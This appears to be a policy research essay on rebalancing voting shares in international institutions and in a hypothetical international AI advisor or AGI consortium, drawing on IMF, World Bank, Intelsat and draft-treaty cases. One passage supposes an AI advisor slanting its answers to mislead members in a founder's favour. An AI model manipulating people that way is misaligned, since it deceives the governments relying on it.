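Unlike the ILO's 1986 amendment, this one does not need any particular country's consent. About 110 members have not accepted it, and only 13 countries hold designated seats, so those 13 cannot be the main obstacle. Many governments seem to have little reason to put the amendment through parliament, since eight more seats among 180 countries would rarely help any one of them.

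### Lipscy's explanation

In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), Lipscy argues that voting shares change when dissatisfied members have good outside options. States with too many votes must then either give some up or watch the institution lose importance.

Two features of a policy area largely determine how good the alternatives to an existing institution are. The first is whether an institution becomes more useful as more countries join, because if it does, a small rival will find it hard to attract members. The second is how much a rival costs to set up.

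The IMF has fewer rivals than the World Bank. The Bank lends mainly for development projects such as roads, power stations and schools. A government can also finance these through a regional development bank or its own aid agency, and private investors fund some of them. The IMF is a lender of last resort, so it needs very large sums at short notice. It also needs to be the main source of help, because a borrower that can choose between rescuers will look for the easiest conditions. Lipscy therefore predicts that the IMF's voting shares will change more slowly than the Bank's.

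The IMF and the World Bank came out of the same conference, have nearly the same members, and use weighted votes. The Bank's founders based its voting shares closely on IMF quotas, so members started from similar positions in both. Using data on members' votes and economic size over several decades, Lipscy found that voting shares responded more to changes in members' economic weight in the Bank than in the IMF.

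Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but it ranked fifth at the IMF until members agreed in 1990 to put it level with Germany. Japan had something to bargain with at the Bank, because it was becoming a major aid donor and could have spent more of that money itself. It linked its contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries to its demand for a higher rank. It had less leverage at the IMF. When Japan proposed a separate Asian Monetary Fund in 1997, the United States and China opposed the plan, and it collapsed within months.

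### Objections to the theory

Differences between the two institutions' voting rules weaken the comparison. The World Bank can increase its capital with three quarters of the votes, while changing IMF quotas has required at least four fifths, and later 85 percent. A country with a fifth of the votes, roughly the American share in the early 1980s, could therefore block a change at the IMF but not at the Bank. This lower threshold may explain some of the Bank's flexibility. Lipscy could reply that the United States had great influence at the Bank even without a formal veto, but his comparison cannot fully separate the effects of competition from those of voting rules.

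China is a harder case for the theory. It has very good outside options in development lending, since its state banks lend on a scale comparable to the World Bank's. Yet a package agreed in 2018 gave it only about 5.7 percent of the Bank's votes, slightly less than its 6.08 percent at the IMF. Competition may have made the Bank respond faster to Japan without winning China a large share. One possible reason is that China is a rival of the United States, while Japan was an ally.

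A fair test of Lipscy's theory also has to assess members' outside options before looking at whether shares moved. Otherwise, one can infer whether a threat to leave was credible from whether shares moved, which is the outcome the theory is meant to explain. Even in a fair test, the theory allows an institution facing competition either to adjust or to decline, so a failure to adjust does not refute it unless the institution also keeps its importance.

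Intelsat partly supports the theory. Its voting shares kept changing in the 1980s and 1990s, when competition was strong, but under a rule that members had adopted earlier. The largest concession came in 1971, when the United States still controlled the rockets that European satellites needed. Europe's alternative to Intelsat was better than in 1964 but still poor. The prospect of future rivals may have influenced American negotiators, as Lipscy's argument suggests, but the promise they had already made may have as well.

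### Did the new development banks speed up IMF reform?

Two new banks are a more recent test. In July 2014 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to create the New Development Bank. That October, 21 Asian countries signed a memorandum to set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China had proposed. Britain applied to join the AIIB in March 2015 despite American objections, and other European countries followed. The AIIB opened on 16 January 2016, ten days before the IMF's 2010 reform took effect.

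The new banks could not have shaped the content of that reform, because members had agreed on it more than three years before either bank was created. At most, the banks helped persuade the US Congress to approve it in December 2015. The Obama administration used them as an argument for approval. In March 2015, Treasury Secretary Jack Lew told a House committee that emerging economies were looking elsewhere because the United States had held up modest reforms at the IMF.

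There is little sign that this changed many votes. Congress failed to approve the reform in December 2014, five months after the New Development Bank was founded. When it later approved the reform, it asked for limits on IMF lending and more oversight, which would not have made the Fund more attractive to China or India. IMF members have not redistributed any votes in the nearly eleven years since the AIIB opened.

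Lipscy's theory can account for this, because both banks compete with the World Bank and not with the IMF. The closest thing to a rival IMF is the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, a $100 billion pool that the same five countries agreed to create in 2014. Under its founding terms, a member could draw only 30 percent of its limit unless it also had an IMF programme. The arrangement therefore relied on the IMF, whose voting shares its founders wanted to change.

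Any pressure from the new banks should have fallen most heavily on the World Bank. Its 2018 package raised China's voting share by about 1.3 percentage points, while the IMF shifted no votes. But the World Bank had already agreed to raise China's share by about 1.6 points in 2010, before either new bank existed. As the theory predicts, the World Bank shifted votes when the IMF did not, but it did not do so any faster after the new banks appeared.

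The founders of the new banks also protected their own shares. China has about 26 percent of the votes in the AIIB. Major decisions, including capital increases, amendments and the election of the president, need approval from two thirds of the governors, who must together hold three quarters of the votes, so China can block them alone. Each founding member also gets 600 extra votes that later members do not.

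The New Development Bank gave each of its five founders 20 percent of the votes. No founder has a veto, but any two can block the most important decisions, which need the support of four founders and two thirds of all votes. The founders must together keep at least 55 percent of the votes, and no other member may have more than 7 percent. Indonesia could join the bank, but even if its economy grew larger than Brazil's or Russia's, it could not get a share equal to a founder's unless the founders changed the rules.

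### The cases compared

The table rates outside options roughly, by what a dissatisfied member could have used at the time. These ratings do not neatly separate the cases where founders gave up voting share from those where they did not. The ILO and the IAEA replaced holders of reserved seats although no comparable organisation existed, because another body could make the decision without the holder's consent. The United States at Intelsat is a more unusual case. It accepted a smaller share even though it could have blocked the new agreement, which would have left the old terms in place, and its partners had no strong rival to turn to.

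| Case | Founding share | Needed for change | Default outcome | Outside option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, elected seats | Six of eleven seats | Two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members | Old Council continues | Poor | Ten of fifteen from 1965; vetoes unchanged |
| Security Council, permanent seats | Five seats with vetoes | Same | Same | Poor | No new seats |
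| IMF | US: 31% of quotas | 85% of votes (originally 80%) | Old shares continue | Poor | US quota share now 17%; no realignment since 2016 |
| World Bank | Based on IMF quotas | 75% of votes for a capital increase | Old shares continue | Good | Japan second by 1984; China gained in 2010 and 2018 |
| Intelsat | US: about 60% of votes | Two thirds of members, with two thirds of quotas | Interim agreement continues | Poor at first, later good | US capped at 40% in 1973; about a fifth by the late 1990s |
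| ILO, holders of reserved seats | Eight seats by criterion | Decision by the League Council, later by the Governing Body | Old list continues | Poor | Holders changed several times |
| ILO, existence of reserved seats | Eight seats, later ten | Two thirds of members, including five of the ten holders | Seats continue | Poor | 1986 amendment not in force |
| IAEA, designated seats | Seats by criterion | Annual decision by the Board | No seat unless chosen again | Poor | Egypt replaced South Africa in 1977 |
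| IAEA, size of the Board | 23 seats | Two thirds of members; for the 1999 change, also a regional list | Old size continues | Poor | 35 seats; 1999 enlargement not in force |
| AIIB | China: about 26% of votes | Two thirds of governors, with 75% of votes | Old shares continue | Good | China keeps its veto |
| New Development Bank | Five founders: 20% each | Four of the five founders, with two thirds of votes | Old shares continue | Good | Founders diluted slightly by new members |

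## How might founding shares in an AI advisor consortium become harder to change?

Owning Intelsat's satellites, which carried telephone calls, did little to help the United States defend its votes. An AI advisor could help more, because the members with the most votes could ask it how to keep them. It might also make those members richer, and a ban on competing systems could leave the other members without an alternative. No such consortium exists, so the evidence comes from draft proposals and experiments with today's AI models. Applying it to a superhuman advisor is conjecture.

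### A draft treaty for a shared AI project

The most specific plan is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Unlike an advisor, such a system could act as well as answer questions, but its owners would have to divide votes in much the same way.

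MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The core idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States make the rest.

The consortium would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with each other. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply things that chip makers cannot do without. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would pay for the project in return for equity.

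| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. These countries would share half of the 10 percent equally and the other half in proportion to population.

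Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company develops the AI, what limits to place on its values, when to release a model, which applicants to turn away and whether to amend the treaty.

In the footnotes to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another copy of the note, MacAskill concedes that this division underrepresents most of the world's population. He argues that it may still be the best feasible option if the project cannot succeed without the United States and the United States would not accept less influence.

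The treaty would be interim. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft has no provision for a missed deadline.

### When 52 percent becomes two thirds

Companies could buy equity in the project but could not vote. The draft distributes votes in proportion to equity and leaves open whether equity without votes counts towards the total. Suppose it does not count, and companies buy all of the remaining 23 percent. Countries would then hold 77 percent of the equity between them, and the US share of the votes would be:

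52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 percent

That is just over two thirds, so the United States would have enough votes for any major decision, including a treaty amendment, without buying more equity. It would still have to pass the founders' separate check, which requires the support of five of the other eight founders.

That check appears in MacAskill's summary and explanatory table, but the draft treaty text requires only two thirds of the votes. If governments signed the text as it stands, the United States could in this case rewrite the treaty by itself. MacAskill presumably did not intend this, since the rule's stated purpose is to constrain American power over the most important decisions.

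The result also depends on whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so non-members might receive a share of the profits but no vote. The table shows the US voting share in each case.

| Who buys the last 23 percent | If the 10 percent carries votes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries | 52.0% | 57.8% |
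| Companies | 67.5% | 77.6% |

If the 10 percent carries votes, the United States reaches two thirds only when companies hold at least 22 of the 23 points, so a few purchases by governments would prevent that. If the 10 percent carries no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 points for the United States to reach two thirds.

Selling the equity in stages has a similar effect. If unsold equity carries no votes, the United States would have the voting share in the bottom row of the table before any equity was sold. Its voting power would be greatest in the early years, when members would choose a company and decide what limits to place on the AI.

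Counting votes as a percentage of all equity would give a very different result. The nine founders together hold 67 percent, barely more than two thirds. If companies owned the last 23 percent, the United States would need either every other founder or some help from countries in good standing to pass a major decision. Whether it could pass one alone or needed almost everyone else would therefore depend on how the treaty says to count votes.

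The United States could block an amendment on any of these counts, because the others would never have more than 48 percent. If the treaty included the founders' check, any four founders could also block one.

### Shares that members can buy and sell

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, perhaps with a cap of about 20 percent for any single country. A country that grew richer could buy a larger share from anyone willing to sell, without an amendment. To get a larger share at the IMF, it would need the agreement of members with 85 percent of the votes.

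But control would not necessarily move with ownership. Bostrom gives the example of share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and suggests that the most powerful class could go to key parties as founder shares. If the founders kept 1 percent of the shares, with 1,000 votes each, and every other share had one vote, the founders would hold about 91 percent of the votes (1,000 of every 1,099). The other investors could trade all their shares among themselves and still be unable to outvote the founders.

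The government of the company's home country would also have power that no shareholder could buy. It could block the release of a model or halt development. Bostrom suggests some protection for foreign investors, such as promises not to nationalise the company and data centres spread over several countries. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys that would let them shut down the American data centres if enough of them acted together.

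The price of shares is another obstacle to rebalancing. If AGI made the company enormously valuable, a country that could not afford shares at the start might be even less able to afford them ten years later. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but thinks they would probably have even less in a purely American project.

### Better advice for the members with the most votes

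If a founder can question the advisor privately before talks on voting shares, the founder might ask which member would drop its demands for the smallest concession, or how to word a clause so that a threshold looks lower than it is. Members without such advice would be at a disadvantage and might not know it.

Some experimental evidence supports both parts of this. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which the AI company Anthropic had AI agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 of its employees. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs each employee had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

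Stronger models also did better in simulated bargaining between firms. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a seller using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned $931 against a buyer using the smaller GPT-5-mini. When the models swapped roles, the seller earned $680.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), however, found that AI negotiators with information about their counterpart's priorities often failed to benefit from it, even though they understood those priorities fairly accurately. When only the seller had this information, the buyer gained and the seller did slightly worse, because the seller made concessions without getting anything of value in return.

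Both sides must agree to a sale, so these experiments are weak evidence about a member that can block a change simply by refusing. The United States delayed the IMF's 2010 reform without needing clever arguments. Good advice would be more useful to a founder that has no veto and must keep the other members divided, or to one whose votes lapse unless it can assemble a majority to renew them.

In those cases a founder would have to persuade people, and AI is already good at that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. AI shifted their views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did.

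The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Most of the effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later. That would not help a member who had to vote the next morning, but delegates usually vote on instructions from their governments, which have time to check what they have heard.

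An advisor could also mislead members slowly, by slanting its answers in a founder's favour. Current chatbots are not very good at this. Kalla and colleagues (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Delegates who asked an advisor directly how to vote might be easier to influence than people chatting about something else.

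It is also unclear whether laboratory results on AI persuasion carry over to politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that they have not so far, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This makes it harder to assume that a founder with better AI would win over other governments, though a superhuman advisor might be much more persuasive than current models.

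Even equal access would not fully remove the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if all sides use the same AI, influence can pass to whoever controls it, for instance by deciding which positions it will argue for. In a consortium, the members that decide what the advisor refuses to answer could have it decline all questions about changing the founding rules, perhaps on the grounds that it should stay out of politics. Under MacAskill's draft, limits on the AI's values count as a major decision and should prevent loyalty to any single country, which offers some protection.

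### Growth that feeds back into votes

Intelsat used a formula that automatically updated members' votes, and this reduced the American share. The same method could have the opposite effect in a consortium if the advisor made some members grow faster than others.

Suppose a consortium gives members votes in proportion to their economies, and members with more votes get more of the advisor's time. Member A starts with 40 percent of the combined economy. Its extra access lets it grow by 6 percent a year while the others grow by 3 percent. The members never vote to give A a majority, but after twenty years it has 54 percent of the combined economy and therefore 54 percent of the votes.

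These growth rates are invented, and no study has measured how much more an advisor would add to one country's growth than to another's. The gap could be close to zero if answers spread quickly or if poorer members had more to gain from them.

A's majority would not count as entrenched in the sense used here, because A would be the largest economy. But its economy would be that large partly because of the votes it received at the start. A member with little access would find it hard to catch up even if the others applied the formula faithfully.

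In *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer fixed votes for a related reason. They argue that population could grow very fast after AGI, especially if countries counted digital minds as citizens. Under one person, one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could take control. They admit that fixed votes might eventually become badly disproportionate.

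Fixed votes would also benefit the smaller members in the example by keeping A at 40 percent of the votes after twenty years. But A's share of economic power would then be larger than its share of votes, and it might start ignoring the consortium's decisions or threaten to leave.

### A ban on rival systems

Under MacAskill's treaty, members would need the project's approval to use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model. Countries outside the project that broke this limit would lose access to AI-related trade. MacAskill wants a temporary monopoly mainly so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it.

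The ban would also remove the most obvious outside option, and in Lipscy's theory outside options give dissatisfied members their bargaining power. If South Korea came to think it had too few votes, it could not respond by building its own advanced system while it remained a member. The list of major decisions does not include approving a training run, so the United States could apparently refuse permission by itself.

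Leaving would also have drawbacks. Membership includes the right to buy the most advanced chips, and the draft has no article on withdrawal. South Korea could leave and stay in good standing only if it kept obeying the limit on training, so it would lose its votes without gaining the freedom to build a rival.

A consortium that prevents a race to build dangerous AI can more easily ignore members with too few votes. One that tolerates competitors has more reason to listen to those members, but less time for caution. Intelsat offers little guidance on resolving this conflict because, as Bostrom notes, an organisation modelled on it would need additional measures to secure a monopoly.

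### How long would a lead last?

If rivals could catch up within months, the founders would have much less power over the other members. Open-weight models give a rough idea of how fast rivals catch up with the best closed models today. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them, while the best closed models are available only through the companies that own them.

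*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight and closed models on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for early 2026.

The gap is wider for some of the skills governments care about most. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months on similar skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

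These periods are short compared with the time it takes to change voting shares. The IMF's 2010 reform took just over five years to come into force, about twenty times as long as Kimi's lag. If a consortium had a similar lead and other countries were free to compete, an excluded country might get a comparable advisor long before it got more votes.

This comparison may be misleading because the figures cover only models that companies have released. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A consortium could keep its best system private for much longer than a company that needs customers.

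Some followers also benefit from the leaders' work by training on the answers of stronger models, a technique called distillation. A consortium could hinder this by restricting who sees its advisor's answers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months under pressure from chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A treaty that banned rival training could widen the lag much further if members could enforce it.

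A gap of months could also matter more in future. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest planning for the possibility that AI rapidly improves itself, giving the first project to build AGI such a large advantage that it becomes in effect a world government. If a decade of progress took three months, a rival three months behind might never catch up. MacAskill has since put more weight on a milder acceleration, which is one reason for his growing doubts about an international project.

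### Chips, money and consent

Even a founder with a long lead would depend on other countries for hardware. MacAskill lists threats that chip-producing countries could make to bring the United States into a joint project. They could withhold processors or the machines that print advanced chips, or they could supply China instead. Other countries could close their markets to American AI products or stop their citizens from working on American projects. The same threats could also help these countries in a later dispute over votes.

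Joining the project might weaken this leverage. MacAskill expects the United States to ask for guaranteed deliveries of chips, perhaps even a promise that the most advanced ones will go only to the project. A country that had signed such a promise would have to break the treaty to withhold its chips, which is its strongest threat. It would keep more leverage if the promise covered a few years at a time and it could bargain over votes at each renewal.

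MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. A 52 percent American contribution to a project of that size would be at least $520 billion. Congress might take as long to approve that as it took to approve the IMF's far smaller request, and other members might have to cover the shortfall. They could ask for votes in exchange, and selling equity in stages would give them several chances to do so.

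Founders could also build a need for consent into the technology. MacAskill would split the encrypted model among the nine founders so that any six could unlock it together. Any four founders could then prevent this by refusing, because the other five would not have enough pieces. This would protect founders only as long as nobody kept an unlocked copy, which would be hard to guarantee once the system was running. MacAskill also wants every founder to have access to switches that shut down the data centres, but doubts that the United States would accept them. In a milder version, each founder would own part of the hardware and be able to destroy only that part.

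### Advice open to every member

An advisor could help the members that want reform as much as those that resist it. Reformers may even have more use for good advice, because they have to agree on a plan and assemble a large majority, while a member with a veto only has to refuse. A superhuman advisor might find a plan for the Security Council that the required 129 states could accept, if one exists. It would be less useful against a permanent member that refused to ratify the plan.

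Bostrom and MacAskill both expect advanced AI to improve later decisions about how to govern it. One reason MacAskill and Hadshar give for making the first treaty interim is that people will design better institutions after more time to think and with AGI's help. But the founders would also have better advice when they renegotiated than when they signed. Whether the delay helped the other members would depend largely on whether they could consult the same system.

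Prices in Anthropic's marketplace are slight evidence that equal access matters. Strong agents sold to weak ones at an average price of $24.18 and to other strong ones at $18.63, although the goods may have differed between the two sets of sales.

Members would also need to be able to question the advisor in private. If every member could see every question, a founder could read its opponents' plans for changing the voting shares and offer one of them a concession before they had agreed on a proposal. Private questions would prevent this, but they would make it easier to hide a request for help with a cyberattack. A consortium could allow private questions only on certain subjects, including its own rules, and have staff who answer to no single member check for abuse.

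## Which founding rules would allow shares to be rebalanced later?

Six kinds of founding rule could let an advisor consortium change its members' shares later: scheduled reviews, shares set by formula, seats assigned by criteria, caps on any one share, amendment thresholds that give no single member a veto, and founding agreements that expire. States have tried all six in other institutions, with mixed results. How well each works depends mostly on what happens when members disagree.

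Without such a rule, members have to agree to reopen the treaty, which seems to be uncommon. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* counts more than 3,000 international investment agreements, of which states had renegotiated or ended about 300. Some of the others may have been left alone because they suited everyone. But Huikuri, a political scientist at the University of Zürich, found that a change in bargaining power was an important factor in whether the weaker party to an investment treaty could renegotiate or end it. A state that stays weak is therefore likely to remain bound by the terms it first signed.

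### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review obliges members to reconsider their shares by a set date, so dissatisfied members don't have to win a vote to get the subject on the agenda. But members can hold a review and change nothing, or not hold it at all. The UN Charter's review conference never met, and the IMF has missed several deadlines for reallocating votes. The World Bank has done somewhat better, but Vestergaard and Wade, who studied its shareholding reviews since 2008, conclude that China, India and Indonesia are still markedly underrepresented relative to the size of their economies.

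A review has more force if failing to agree has consequences. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has no weighted votes, but it has a review of this kind. On 1 July 2026, its sixth anniversary, each government had to declare whether it wanted to extend the agreement for another 16 years. Mexico and Canada did, but the United States declined to renew it "in its current form", according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), so the three governments must now hold a review every year.

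If the United States, Mexico and Canada never agree to extend the USMCA, it ends in 2036. Mexico's economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, described ten more years as the worst case (Xinhua, *Mexico to formally seek 16-year USMCA extension*, 2026), although any party can withdraw on six months' notice. Rahn reported in *US declines to renew USMCA trade pact with Mexico, Canada* (2026) that the Trump administration wanted changes and that long negotiations would probably follow.

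The review clause has kept the three governments negotiating, but it has not made them equal. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that by November the United States was taxing about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50 percent. In an advisor consortium, a review that could end the whole agreement would help whichever member could best do without it, probably the founder with the most hardware.

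### Formula-based shares

With a formula, members can calculate their shares instead of bargaining over percentages. The European Central Bank (ECB) has used one since it began. National central banks own the ECB's capital in proportion to their countries' shares of the European Union's population and GDP, weighted equally. The ECB recalculates each bank's capital share every five years and whenever the number of contributing central banks changes. It has done so nine times since 1999, according to the ECB's *Capital subscription* (2026).

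These adjustments go ahead even though some central banks lose share. The ECB (2018) announced that in January 2019 the shares of 16 central banks would rise and those of 12 would fall. Germany, the largest holder, had more than 24 percent before the first adjustment in 2004 and has 21.8 percent now, partly because more countries have joined the EU. The European Commission supplies the data, so no central bank calculates its own share, and the banks transfer capital among themselves to match the new figures.

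Rebalancing shares was easier for the ECB than it would be for an advisor consortium. The ECB's capital shares mainly determine how much each central bank pays in and receives in profits. Votes on interest rates rotate under a separate system, which the 2019 adjustment did not change. Governments might resist much harder if a formula reallocated votes on what an AI may answer.

A member can defeat a formula for setting shares by keeping the right to refuse its results, as at the IMF, where the formula only guides negotiations. A member can also press for a new formula when it dislikes the old one's results. Intelsat avoided the first problem after 1973 by recalculating shares from members' use of its satellites, without a vote on each change.

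### Seats given by criterion

A consortium could reserve some board seats for the members that rank highest on a measure such as population or computing power, instead of giving every member a percentage of the votes. A state that rose high enough in the ranking would gain a seat without anyone amending the treaty. The ILO and the IAEA have both replaced seat holders this way.

When seats are allocated by rank, small differences can decide who gets one. If the ten largest members get seats, a country with 4.1 percent of the total may have one while a country with 4.0 percent has none. States near the cut-off therefore have good reason to dispute the statistics, and existing institutions have sometimes avoided the argument by adding seats. A consortium could make losses less abrupt by letting a member keep its seat until it has fallen below the cut-off at two successive counts.

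Members can also defeat a criterion by postponing the count, or by wording it vaguely and letting the current board interpret it. Reserved seats would do little for a rising state if members made major decisions by weighted vote, because its percentage of the vote would stay the same.

### Caps on any one share

A cap limits the votes of the largest member, no matter how much it pays or how much it uses the system. Intelsat's 40 percent cap ended the American majority in one step. Members can apply a cap without a formula, as long as they have a rule for distributing the votes above it.

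Suppose a new rule caps a member with 52 percent of the votes at 40 percent, and the other members divide the surplus in proportion to their existing votes. Their combined share rises from 48 to 60 percent, so each member's share grows by a quarter. The capped member can no longer pass ordinary decisions alone, but it can still block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. Removing that veto would require a cap of one third or lower.

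A founder could get around a cap by bringing in close allies to vote with it, or by lending poorer states the money for their contributions in return for support. Even without such tactics, a cap does little for a small member whose importance has grown, because the surplus goes mostly to members that already have many votes.

### Amendment thresholds no single member can block

If one founder has 52 percent of the votes, the others have only 48, so that founder can block an amendment under any majority rule. Lowering an amendment threshold based only on votes therefore can't help while one member has more than half of them.

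The founders would have to count members as well as votes, as Intelsat did on its board after 1973. A consortium of 30 members could let amendments pass with either two thirds of the votes or the support of 24 members. The large founder would then need six allies to block a change, though it might win over six small states with aid or extra time using the advisor.

Counting members could also let countries that pay little of the cost outvote those that pay most of it. Founders might accept this only for changes in voting shares, and only with a limit on how much of its share any member could lose at once.

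Very high amendment thresholds can burden even states that accepted them willingly. The Energy Charter Treaty protects investments in energy, including fossil fuels, and its members can amend it only unanimously. Kouroutakis (2022), in *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law*, describes how this unanimity rule left European governments with obligations that conflicted with their climate commitments. He advises drafters to avoid very rigid rules unless they have a very good reason, because nobody can foresee everything that will happen under a treaty with no end date.

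### Founding agreements that expire

If an agreement has an expiry date, members that want to keep the old terms have to seek support for renewing them. Such dates are common. In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of agreements registered with the UN and found that the typical one had a time limit, as did more than 80 percent of those on economic matters.

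In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos explains time limits as a form of insurance. States that expect their benefits from an agreement to change may refuse to join, and a time limit reduces the risk of being stuck with bad terms. She found that time limits were more common when uncertainty was greater and less common when they were burdensome. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds that existing agreements and institutions also affect the choice. The value of a superhuman advisor is highly uncertain, so by Koremenos's reasoning its founders should want a time limit.

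Whether a treaty ends when its initial term expires depends on the wording. Kouroutakis distinguishes a sunset clause, which ends a treaty automatically, from a duration clause, which only guarantees it a minimum life. The Montreux Convention of 1936, which governs shipping through the Turkish straits, had a 20-year term but is still in force because it continues until a party gives notice. The European Coal and Steel Community had a 50-year term and ended on schedule in July 2002. Its members had other European treaties to fall back on, which an advisor consortium might not have.

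If a deadline depends on an event, members can also argue about whether the event has happened. The deadline for permanent arrangements in Forethought's draft treaty depends partly on when the project develops AGI. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. A founder with influence over that committee could postpone the renegotiation for years.

Founders can also defeat an expiry date by stalling until the other members accept an extension to save the institution. The agreement could prevent this by having only the voting shares expire. The formula's shares or equal votes would then replace them, and the rest of the agreement would continue. Kouroutakis calls an expiry clause that covers only part of a treaty "sectional". The Treaty of Versailles had several, which ended some economic sanctions on Germany after five years.

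### One consortium under three rules

Suppose a consortium has one large founder with 52 percent of the votes, other founders with 15 percent between them, and later members with 33 percent. After ten years, the agreed measure of weight gives them 35, 15 and 50 percent, and these figures stay the same from then on. The large founder would have to give up 17 percentage points to match the measure.

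If shares are fixed and changing them takes 85 percent of the vote, a founder with 52 percent can block any change, because the other members' 48 percent is 37 points too few. The later members hold 33 percent, so they could also block a change if they voted together. The other founders could not, because they hold only 15 percent, which leaves everyone else with exactly the 85 percent needed.

Even if a formula's result takes effect only with the founder's consent, the formula at least establishes what the shares ought to be. Later members can cite an official figure of 50 percent, and the founder may have to explain its refusal or offer something in return. But the founder can still refuse and keep its 52 percent indefinitely.

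Automatic adjustment changes shares by default instead of requiring members to approve each change. Suppose each adjustment closes half the gap between actual and measured shares, unless members with two thirds of the votes block it. The first comes in year ten and the next in year fifteen.

| Rule | Shares after year 10 | Shares after year 15 | Who can stop a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares, 85 percent threshold | 52 / 15 / 33 | 52 / 15 / 33 | Large founder alone, or later members together |
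| Formula with founder's consent | 52 / 15 / 33 if it refuses | 52 / 15 / 33 if it refuses | Large founder alone |
| Automatic adjustment | 43.5 / 15 / 41.5 | 39.25 / 15 / 45.75 | Members with two thirds of the votes |

The columns give the large founder first, then the other founders, then later members. Under automatic adjustment, the large founder has 35 + 17 × 0.5ⁿ percent after n adjustments, so its share approaches 35 percent but never reaches it.

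The founders start with a combined 67 percent, just over two thirds, so they could block the adjustment in year ten. If they allowed it, their share would fall to 58.5 percent and they would need later members' help to block the next one. If they blocked it, they would keep their 67 percent and could block again in year fifteen.

The founders would have almost no votes to spare. If eight other founders had equal votes, each would hold just under 1.9 percent. If one of them refused to join the bloc, its share would fall to 65.1 percent and the adjustment could go ahead, unless a later member took that founder's place. The eight would lose no votes as a group under the adjustment, so the large founder would have to offer them some other reason to help block it.

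The drafters could close this gap by requiring 70 percent of the vote to block an adjustment. They could also count votes on each adjustment using the shares members would hold after it, which would give the founders 58.5 percent from the start.

At 43.5 percent, the large founder could no longer pass ordinary decisions alone, but it could still block any decision that needed two thirds. It could do so even at 35 percent, because the other members would have only 65 percent, just short of two thirds. Later members would gain the same blocking power in year ten, when their share rose from 33 to 41.5 percent.

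Formal shares may also matter less in practice than in this arithmetic. Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously under the interim agreement, according to Forethought, even though the United States had a majority.

A more serious problem is that AI could change a lot in ten years, and the members might make the most important decisions before any votes move. They could start earlier and adjust every year, closing about 13 percent of the gap each time to keep the same overall pace. But the large founder would then lose its majority at the first adjustment, falling to 49.8 percent, so it would probably demand a later start.

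### Choosing a measure of weight

The figures of 35, 15 and 50 percent could come from many measures. Suppose members gave equal weight to population, money, computing power and exposure to harm. The figures in this table are invented, but they average to those percentages.

| Measure | Large founder | Other founders | Later members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5% | 7% | 88% |
| Money (GDP) | 45% | 25% | 30% |
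| Computing power | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| Exposure to harm | 15% | 16% | 69% |
| Average | 35% | 15% | 50% |

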